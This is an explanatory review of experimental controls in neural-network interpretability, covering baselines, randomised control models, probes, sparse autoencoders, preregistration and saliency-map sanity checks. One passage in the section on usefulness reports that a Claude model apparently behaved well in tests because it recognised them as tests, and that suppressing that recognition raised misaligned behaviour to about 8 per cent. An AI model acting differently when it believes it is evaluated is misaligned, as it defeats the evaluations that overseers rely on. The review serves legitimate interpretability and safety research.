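# Controlled experiments in interpretability: separating the effects of training from properties of the explanation, and testing relationships between features

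## What interpretability experiments compare

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but nobody specifies what each weight is for. Researchers therefore record the network's internal states, look for patterns in them and propose explanations, for example that one part of the network responds to French text. A controlled experiment tests such an explanation by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and measuring the difference.

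Research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows how an explanation can go wrong without such a test. BERT's final layer turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that gave the highest values at one position in that list, neuron 221. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a natural label. With the network unchanged, the top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events, or perhaps were sentences that open with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

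A researcher who had stopped after the Quora questions would have held a perfectly readable label. At least five things could have produced it:

- The input data may have supplied the theme, since a collection of questions covers only a narrow slice of what people write.
- The architecture, meaning the way the layers connect, can carry regularities of the text into the network without any learning, which may be why Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, could draw readable explanations from networks with randomised weights.
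- Training may have taught the network to detect songs. This is what most readers take such a label to mean.
- The explanation method looks only at the top ten sentences and asks what they share, and ten sentences that lie close together inside the network will usually share something.
- The scorer, a person or a language model that judges whether the label fits, may accept a loose fit.

### From activations to labels

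An activation is the vector of numbers that a network produces at a given layer for a given input. For example, BERT's 768 numbers for one sentence can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that researchers think the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. The further the activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. A single neuron is a direction that runs along one axis. The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that it holds for some concepts, and counterexamples showing that in some networks it does not hold for every feature.

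Researchers who already have a property in mind usually train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the property from the network's activations. For instance, a probe might learn from a thousand labelled film reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using only BERT's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not that the network uses this information.

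A sparse autoencoder (SAE) serves when there is no list of properties to start from. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them on its open Gemma 2 language models, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the formulas. An encoder turns the activation x, with n numbers, into a much longer list f(x), with M numbers:

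f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then turns the list back into an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b hold the SAE's own weights. The function σ sets small values to zero, so that most entries of f(x) vanish. Each of the M entries belongs to one latent, a unit of the dictionary, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. If only latents 12 and 340 are active, with strengths 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is three times the first direction plus half the second, plus the constant b_dec. Training minimises

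‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second counts the active latents. A larger λ buys sparsity at the price of accuracy.

A latent is a candidate for a feature, so the two have different names. The SAE is also a trained network, so its dictionary reflects its own training objective as well as the network under study. Its reconstructions also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

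These dictionaries are too large to label by hand, so language models label them. In an early protocol, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) split web text into fragments of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found the 20 fragments on which a latent was most active. GPT-4 received five of them, with the latent's activity on each token, and proposed an explanation. A language model then predicted the latent's activity on other fragments from the explanation alone. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is one kind of autointerpretability score, known as simulation.

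Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced scoring methods that take less compute than earlier ones. In detection, the scoring model is given whole passages and picks out those on which the latent should be active. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are correct. One latent was active on phrases such as "will return to", "go back to" and "forced to retreat", and the explaining model described it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

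A label can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right tokens but misses the contexts in which they matter. Labels for the same latent can also differ depending on which examples the explaining model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that showing the model only the passages that activated the latent most strongly produced specific labels that failed to cover its weaker activity, whereas passages from every level of activity sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much.

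Probes, SAEs and labels all rest on observation, whereas an intervention changes the network and records what follows. Ablation removes a component by setting it to zero or to an average value. For example, a researcher might switch off a supposed "French" latent and check whether the network still continues a French sentence in French. Patching copies activations from one run into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the network processes "the capital of Italy is", and the experimenter copies some of the activations into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations carry information about the country. The test can't detect information that both runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Causal claims about features require interventions like these, and also raise other difficulties.

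### Variables, baselines and controls

In an experiment, the experimenter changes the independent variable, measures the dependent variable, and keeps the control variables fixed. For neuron 221, the independent variable was the text collection and the dependent variable was the common theme of the top sentences. The network, the neuron and the procedure for reading the sentences stayed the same, so the change of theme must come from the text.

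van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, applied the same logic to autointerpretability scores. They varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation, each separately, and compared the effects with those of switching to another type of SAE. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. Two teams that each publish a score for their own SAE, each with its own draw of passages, may well be comparing the draws. The scoring model was a control variable throughout, so these figures contain no estimate of how much a different scorer would have moved the results.

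"Control" also has another sense, which people use loosely. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, note that laboratories use "negative control" for untreated groups, groups receiving standard care and separate populations that should not respond. They clarify the term with a hypothetical trial of coffee and blood pressure.

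An experimenter compares the treatment with a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which effect the experiment measures. In a study of coffee and blood pressure, comparing caffeinated coffee with decaf isolates the effect of caffeine, while comparing it with water measures the effect of everything in the coffee except the fluid. A negative control is a condition that should have no effect, given what is already known, such as sitting quietly. If blood pressure rises anyway, something other than the drink is raising it. A positive control is a condition with a known effect, such as taking a drug that reliably raises blood pressure. If the reading stays flat after the drug, the cuff may be broken, so a flat reading after coffee would not be evidence that coffee has no effect.

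All of these have counterparts in interpretability. For a positive control, researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights and check whether a method recovers it, since they already know the correct explanation. For a negative control, Heap and colleagues replaced the vector representing each input token with fresh random noise, so that no token had a consistent representation. Fuzzing scores for the resulting latents fell close to chance, as they should.

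The BERT study used both a negative control and a baseline. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. The randomly drawn sets were the negative control, which measured how readily the annotators saw patterns in sentences that had not been selected using a neuron, including patterns that arise because some topics are common in the text collection. Both annotators found a pattern in 14 per cent of the 29 random sets, compared with 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for 25 neurons. For the baseline, the study ranked sentences along 33 random directions in BERT's activation space, and the figure was 82 per cent. The neurons had no advantage over this baseline, so a readable pattern was no evidence that a neuron was a special unit of meaning. The random directions still lay inside a trained BERT, so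 testing whether training contributed to the patterns requires a different network.

### The dead salmon

The best-known negative control in this literature comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed the fish 15 photographs of people in social situations, each for ten seconds with twelve seconds of rest between them, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then used a standard analysis to compare the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which the scanner divides space.

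Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, some in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. A voxel with no real signal passes this threshold less than once in a thousand times, so up to about eight of the 8,064 voxels would pass by chance on average. The researchers then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, and the other limits the probability of any false positive. No voxel survived either correction, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

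The same sixteen voxels might have passed for a discovery in a living volunteer, because nobody knows beforehand which voxels should respond. In the dead salmon none should have, so every voxel the analysis returned was an error of the analysis. The poster argues against skipping the correction, which the major software packages already offered, but gives no reason to distrust the scanner.

A negative control exposes only the errors that it shares with the real experiment. A dead fish has no pulse and does not breathe, so it cannot reveal errors that a pulse or breathing would cause in a living subject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any full analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, and makes a similar distinction. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes findings that are only noise, but it does not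 remove an effect that is well above chance yet no larger than the effect in a network with random weights.

### Cosine similarity and its random baseline

Claims about how features relate to one another often come down to the angle between two directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

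The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, have a cosine of about 0.71.

To interpret the cosine between two directions, we need to know what cosine unrelated directions would have. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random unit vectors (vectors of length one) in d dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine averages zero, so its standard deviation is exactly 1/√d. This is about 0.036 for BERT's 768 dimensions and about 0.021 for the 2,304 dimensions of the smallest Gemma 2 model.

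In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine as small as 0.1 is almost five standard deviations from zero if the directions are random. Such a cosine is unlikely to arise by chance between two latents chosen in advance, but a search over many pairs can easily find one, just as testing many voxels produced false positives in the salmon study. An SAE with 16,384 latents, the smallest size in Gemma Scope, has about 134 million pairs. If all its directions were random, roughly 200 of those pairs would still have cosines above 0.1 or below −0.1.

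The figure of 1/√d also assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but activations are not. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of four text collections a sentence came from, using only BERT's activation, because each collection occupied its own region. Directions fitted to such clustered data can have cosines well above 1/√d without any shared meaning, so a fair baseline has to reproduce the clustering.

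## Writing down the claim and its comparison before the experiment

A fair baseline depends on the claim, and many interpretability claims are too vague to have one. For example, "The model represents sentiment in layer 8" doesn't specify a measurement, a comparison, or a result that would disprove it. A probe that predicts sentiment better than chance seems to support the claim, and so does a latent labeled "praise". If both tests failed, someone could still argue that layer 8 represents sentiment in some other form.

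*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how ape language researchers in the 1970s watched apes use sign language and noted the most impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. They never stated a null hypothesis, an account of what they would see if the animals had no language. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee named Nim, eventually documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly cueing Nim, and that one famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was only a repeated request for an orange.

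Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, found that interpretability studies also often lacked concrete null and alternative outcomes. A striking visualisation can feel like understanding even if it is inaccurate.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

A testable version of the sentiment claim is that a linear probe on BERT's average activation at layer 8 classifies unseen film reviews as favourable or unfavourable more accurately than the same probe does on copies of BERT with re-randomised weights. The claim fails if the probe's accuracy on BERT falls within the range of its accuracies on those copies.

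*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this experiment for every layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences from IMDb and 100 re-randomised copies of the model. The probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish the trained BERT from the copies at any layer. A researcher who had compared the probe only with guessing would have reported a discovery. The gap between the trained BERT and the copies widened in the later layers, so a larger sample might reveal an effect of training.

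*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. A probe compared only with guessing is unlikely to reveal this, because an untrained network would also have passed.

### Four claims behind the word "represents"

A property is decodable if some specified probe can read it off the activations. Even for this modest claim, a negative result is hard to interpret. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made ten copies of each of a set of arithmetic word problems, varying a single digit, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. A probe given only the differences between the copies identified the digit correctly 79 to 88 per cent of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth. A standard probe, which is also exposed to all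 the other variation between questions, was correct only 12 to 27 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Its poor accuracy did not mean that the digit was missing from the activations. A positive result is also limited evidence, because an irrelevant colour word left a trace at the same position. A successful probe may therefore be detecting information carried over from the question rather than anything the model worked out from it.

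A property is learned if training made it decodable, or more decodable than it was. The randomised copies of BERT test for this.

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses a property that a probe can read from its activations. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The model has to work out the country but never writes it. From layer 12 onwards, a probe at the last token identified the country correctly at least 92 per cent of the time, yet replacing the entire activation there had no effect on the answer. At an earlier token, swapping only the part of the activation that encoded the country redirected the answer 79 percentage points more often than swapping a random part.

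Even a clear effect from an intervention doesn't establish what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain region in zebra finches. The birds' singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence the region, but recovers after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstates the region's own part in singing. A claim that a model uses a component should therefore specify what the intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged.

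Something, such as film reviews in the training text, is needed for learning a skill or a feature if the model would not have acquired that skill or feature without it. Experiments on the finished model cannot establish this. The model may rely on one feature even though it would have learned another that worked as well if it had been trained without the first. It may also have needed something early in training that it no longer uses.

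| Claim | Sentiment example | Control it calls for | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A linear probe reads sentiment from layer 8 | The same probe with shuffled labels, and a positive control with a property that is certainly present | Accuracy no better than with shuffled labels, although the probe passes its positive control |
| Learned | Training made sentiment easier to read | The same probe on control models with randomised weights | Accuracy within the range of the control models |
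| Used by the model | Sentiment information in layer 8 affects the model's verdict on a review | Swapping the sentiment component between reviews, compared with swapping a random component and swapping the whole activation | No more effect than the random swap, although swapping the whole activation works |
| Needed for learning | Without film reviews in its training text, the model would not have learned to recognise sentiment | Retrained models, over several seeds, with an equal amount of other text in place of the reviews | The retrained models recognise sentiment equally well |

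### Queries, admissible explanations and an error measure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives such claims a common mathematical form. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, judged by how well it can be used to answer questions about the network. An interpretability task has three parts, written (μ, ℰ, D).

The first part, μ, is a distribution over queries: which questions the explanation should answer, and how much each one counts. A query can concern observation ("which label goes with this activation?") or intervention ("what would the network output if we set this activation to zero?"). The set ℰ contains the admissible explanations, such as all linear probes or all subsets of the network's components. D measures the error of an answer. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

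L_μ(e) = E_{q∼μ}[ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ]

Here C is the network and the inputs under study, q(C) is the true answer to query q, and S_e(q) is the explanation's answer. For the sentiment probe, each query is a request for the label of one review given its activation at layer 8, ℰ contains the linear classifiers, and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A probe that misclassifies 150 of 1,000 unseen reviews has an estimated risk of 0.15. To find out whether the model uses sentiment, a researcher has to change μ so that the queries are about what the model would output after a swap. A risk of 0.15 on the old queries does not guarantee any particular risk on the new ones.

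An explanation can fail in four ways:

- Estimation error means that the result would change with another sample, seed or hyperparameter, or that the researcher skipped a correction for multiple comparisons. Trying the probe on all twelve layers of BERT and reporting the best is an example.
- Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits poorly. If sentiment lies along a curve in activation space, no linear probe will capture it well. The sign of this is a high residual risk, the lowest risk that any member of ℰ reaches.
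- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim arises when, for instance, a researcher measures whether sentiment is decodable and reports that the network computes it.

Standard statistical methods handle estimation error, and control models expose many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, and the remedy depends on its source. When many different probes fit the same activations, the usual remedy is to restrict ℰ, for example to simpler probes. When a network contains two pathways that each suffice for the same output, an explanation that names either one passes a simple ablation test. The remedy then is to use more discriminating queries, such as what happens when the experimenter sets one pathway to a chosen value.

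Using fewer queries cannot rule out more explanations, because an explanation that predicts the correct answer to every query also predicts the correct answers for any subset. If several explanations remain, the result to report is the whole set.

The framework requires researchers to disclose their choice of queries and admissible explanations, so that a reader can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption. Researchers can still choose queries or explanations that favour the conclusion they prefer.

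### Validity when the claim concerns training

Claims about learning need a quantity of their own. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change a to a training recipe ψ on an outcome y as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y(a) is the outcome with the change and y(∅) the outcome of the unmodified recipe.

Suppose the claim is that film reviews in the training text make sentiment readable at layer 8 of a small language model. The change, a, replaces the reviews with an equal amount of other text, and y is the accuracy of the layer 8 probe. An experimenter trains five pairs of models, with one seed per pair. The models trained without reviews average 0.81 and the unmodified models average 0.87, so the estimate of τ is −0.06. König and colleagues adapt four types of validity from the social sciences, and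 each gives a different reason to question this hypothetical estimate.

Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable. If accuracy routinely differs by 0.05 between seeds, a single pair of models could show a gap of 0.06 by chance, and even five pairs may be too few to rule this out.

Internal validity concerns whether the reviews caused the difference. The experimenter replaced the reviews with other text because deleting them would also have shortened the training text. Causal effects are much harder to establish by comparing public models than by training new ones. König and colleagues point out that newer model families need less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Architectures changed over those years, but developers also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks, so the gain may not come from the architectures.

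External validity is whether the effect also holds for the training recipe of interest, such as that of a model a hundred times larger. Such extrapolation sometimes works. One developer accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But most of the scaling laws used for this predict the training objective's error on new text, and several stopped holding when the mix of training data changed. A probe's accuracy may not scale as smoothly as that error.

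Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and outcome in the experiment match those in the claim. Fine-tuning a finished model on extra reviews takes far less compute than retraining it, but it is a different treatment. Privacy researchers have made this substitution and overestimated how much a model leaks about text it saw only once, because they fine-tuned on the same text several times. The measured outcome can also differ from the one in the claim. Probe accuracy measures how well a probe can read sentiment from the model, so even a perfect estimate of τ would not show that training on the reviews caused the model to use sentiment.

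### Exploratory work, confirmatory work and preregistration

Precise claims usually come from exploratory work, which generates hypotheses for confirmatory work to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands, and Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as the natural starting point for a hypothesis.

Exploratory results are misleading when a researcher presents them as tests of a claim written down in advance. Someone who tries a probe on twelve layers, with three ways of averaging over tokens and two kinds of classifier, has run 72 analyses. A few of them will probably succeed by chance, just as some voxels in the dead salmon's brain scan appeared active by chance, and the published paper may show only one.

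Preregistration guards against this. Before seeing the results, the researcher deposits a dated plan with the hypothesis, the main outcome, the test and the rule for deciding. Sion (2026) did this in *Before the Choice*, which tests whether a language model that is about to choose between two paths holds information about the one it will reject. The model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, read descriptions of small mazes with rewards and answered A or B. A probe on the activation just before the answer had to pick, from six candidates, the state two steps along the rejected path. The mazes came in pairs that differed on that path, and the probe scored only if it was right about both mazes in a pair, which random guessing would achieve 1 time in 36.

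Sion developed the probe on one set of 4,800 mazes and sealed a second set of the same size for a single test. The registered rule required the probe to beat each of four baselines, with the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference above zero. Fewer than 180 usable pairs would have counted as insufficient data. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 2.0 per cent, while a baseline using only simple features of the text and the model's own answer scored 19.5 per cent, so the hypothesis failed. The development data had already suggested this result, and the plan prevented Sion from switching to another layer or score in response.

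The study also shows that preregistration, although it guards against changing the analysis to suit the results, does not make a probe sensitive. In exploratory follow-ups, which Sion reports separately, the word vectors that the probe used to tell the candidates apart could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. The negative result therefore counts against this probe and leaves open whether the model holds the information. In a redesigned follow-up whose positive controls did pass, accuracy was 52 per cent, within the range expected by chance when guessing averages 50 per cent.

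A good plan includes a positive control and states what follows if it fails. Under Merin's rules, a model counts as using a value if swapping the relevant part of the activation redirects the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random swap, with the confidence interval above zero. It counts as not using the value if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Results in between are "unclear", and there is no verdict if the positive control fails. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a numerical threshold before the analysis keeps researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

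Studies that use a language model as a judge have more to decide in advance. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks for the judge's exact prompt and version, and for a rule on refused or malformed answers, since dropping those answers can change the result. Autointerpretability scores need the same details specified in advance, because a researcher could otherwise try several scoring prompts and report only the most favorable result.

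### What to report

The workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* translates into six things that a paper should contain:

- The target: which behaviour, on which inputs, with which queries, admissible explanations and error measure. Plain words will do, as long as the authors could fill in the formula if a reader asked.
- The residual risk, so that readers can see whether the best available explanation is any good.
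- Whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and if it does not, the full set of survivors.
- The uncertainty, meaning how much the result varies across seeds, datasets, checkpoints and choices of analysis.
- The comparison with control models or shuffled labels, including comparisons that went badly.
- The scope: whether the claim is that the property is decodable, learned, used or needed for learning, and which rival accounts remain open.

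Readers also need to know which analyses the authors planned. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) calls an analysis exploratory if the authors set no decision rule in advance, and post hoc if they formulated the statement after seeing the result. It lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the failures. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) appends outcomes to its registered rules without editing them, and discloses that one planned check was never run.

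Most of this work takes little compute. Controls for a finished model need no retraining, and some need at most one pass through the network. Researchers can estimate uncertainty from activations they have already saved.

### Objections from better methods and from usefulness

Many of the repairs to interpretability methods so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that recognising them as such makes it easier to apply them consistently. Some researchers instead regard the failures of interpretability as faults of particular methods, which better methods will remove without any statistical apparatus. Sion's first probe is an example in their favour, because no confidence interval would have rescued it and a new design improved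 the study.

A researcher also needs a way to tell whether a new method is better. Merin's first test of whether a value depends on the arithmetic operation was negative in a case where the model certainly computed the value. Merin then devised another test and applied it only after it had passed two new positive controls.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team regrets having spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs, because it could not tell what a lower error meant for their usefulness (*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, 2025). The team has given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on which success would indicate progress towards a practical goal.

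Its leading example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. On the pragmatic view, a result like this matters more than whether the direction is the true representation of a concept.

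Usefulness is a good test if the claim is only that a method helps with a task, but the test still needs a baseline. Subtracting any large vector can disturb a network, so we can't attribute the 8 per cent to test recognition without the corresponding figure for random vectors of the same length. The DeepMind team learned more from SAEs once it made such comparisons. It had predicted that probes built on a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

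In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered test of whether explanations help people understand an image classifier. They asked 240 people to work out which attributes of abstract animals, such as colour or leg position, the classifier relied on. One group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, and another saw images altered step by step to change the classifier's output. A baseline group saw only ordinary examples, sorted by that output. The concept group answered 32 per cent of the questions correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The group with altered images reached 84.5 per cent and the baseline group 80.8 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without the baseline group, the result for altered images would have looked like a success for the explanations.

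## Building control models that did not learn

To show that a network learned something, an experimenter has to compare it with a network that did not learn it but is otherwise as similar as possible. The experimenter can make such a control model by copying the network and overwriting its weights with random numbers. This takes very little computing, but deciding what the copy should keep is harder.

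### The randomisation test for saliency maps

The best-known early test of this kind concerned image classifiers. A saliency map marks each pixel of an image according to how much it mattered for the classifier's answer. The simplest map is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the classifier's score for a class, such as a species of bird. A large value means that a slight change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Guided backpropagation is a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures.

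In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the classifier learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random values and recomputed the map for the same image. In one version they randomised the layers in turn, starting from the output, until every layer was random. In another they randomised a single layer and left the rest intact. If the map stays the same, it can't contain information about the weights that were replaced.

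Gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without any training. The architecture may explain the resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with one layer of 3 × 3 filters and found that its value at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active across a clear sky, so the gradient there is constant. The pattern of active units changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline appears in the map even if the filter is random.

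In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. They trained the same architecture until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, but its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The maps from guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of the digit.

### What later work made of the test

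Later critics accepted that an explanation of a network should change when the network's weights change. They objected to how the test measured change, how thoroughly it randomised the network and which images it used.

The measurement problem is clearest for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values. In an early version of the test, the method's maps for trained and random networks were almost perfectly correlated. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent the method, defended it in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* by attributing the correlation to shared zeros. Integrated gradients gives every black pixel a value of zero whether or not the network was trained, and nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten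 digit are black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Even two vectors of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their positions.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They also multiplied the same image by two unrelated random vectors, and the two products had an average correlation of 0.42. In this comparison, "no relationship" therefore corresponds to 0.42 rather than zero. The early version had also discarded the signs of the values, and with the signs restored, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero. Adebayo and colleagues reported both kinds of correlation in their full paper and noted that a viewer could still make out the bird even when the signed correlation was zero.

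A map of pure noise would do very well in the test because it is different every time. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that the test therefore favours gradient maps, which are noisy. They then blurred parts of each image and checked which maps best predicted the effect on the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

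Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. The first averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. This reduced the advantage of noisy methods, but the largest gap between methods on one network shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34. The second measured how much the map's entropy, or disorder, rises once every layer is random. No method was consistently best by this measure.

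Randomising layers can also leave much of the network working. If the lower layers discard information about the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, even when the layers above are randomised. Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass a randomised layer. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, and its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. Because the network's output changed little, a faithful map should also change little.

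Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images can decide the outcome of a sanity check. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network may well do so too. If both networks' maps highlight the digit, both may be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from a certain group of classes. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both photographs. The evidence is mainly example maps, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

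### What each control model keeps

The same choices arise for language models. Most of them are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, called its embedding, and pass it through a stack of blocks. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and researchers often record activations there.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists most of the following control models and recommends that researchers report which they chose, because each is used to answer a different question.

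| Control model | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at initialisation | Architecture and starting weights | All training, including any change in the size of the weights | Does the architecture give this result before training? |
| Re-randomised weights | Architecture, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights | Are weights of the right size enough? |
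| Randomised blocks with trained embeddings | The above, and the learned token vectors | Everything the blocks learned | Is the result already present in the token vectors? |
| One re-initialised block | All other weights | What one block learned | Does the result depend on this block? |
| Rotated activations | Lengths of activations and angles between them | Alignment with individual neurons | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
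| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture, seed and the data up to that point | Later training | When does the result appear? |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and training procedure | The relationship between inputs and labels | Would training on anything give this result? |

A researcher might claim that a latent in layer 8 responds to French. If a similar latent appears in a model with trained embeddings and random blocks, the trained embeddings are enough to produce it. If it also appears when the embeddings are random, it needs no learned weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the control with trained embeddings for probes that predict a place's location from its name.

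Results from re-initialising one block are hard to interpret, although this looks like the most precise of these controls. Every block in a transformer has a skip connection, so Binder and colleagues' finding about ResNet-34 probably applies to transformers too. Suppose an experimenter re-initialises block 6 of 12 and the French latent at layer 8 survives. Block 6 may have contributed nothing, or the information may have bypassed it through the skip connection. If the latent disappears, the trained block 6 may have computed it, or the re-initialised block's random output may have disrupted blocks 7 and 8. Recording activations directly after block 6 removes the second ambiguity, because no later block has acted yet.

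A rotation multiplies every activation by the same random orthogonal matrix Q, which turns the space without stretching it. Dot products do not change:

(Qx) · (Qy) = x · y

If a linear probe with weights w reads sentiment from x, a probe with weights Qw reads it equally well from the rotated activations Qx. A linear probe will always score the same on this control, so equal scores give no evidence about learning. An SAE can be rotated in the same way, by applying Q to its encoder and decoder directions. The control is useful for testing claims about single neurons, such as that neuron 221 in BERT is a special unit of meaning, because after a rotation position 221 holds an arbitrary mixture of the original neurons. The random directions in the BERT study served the same purpose.

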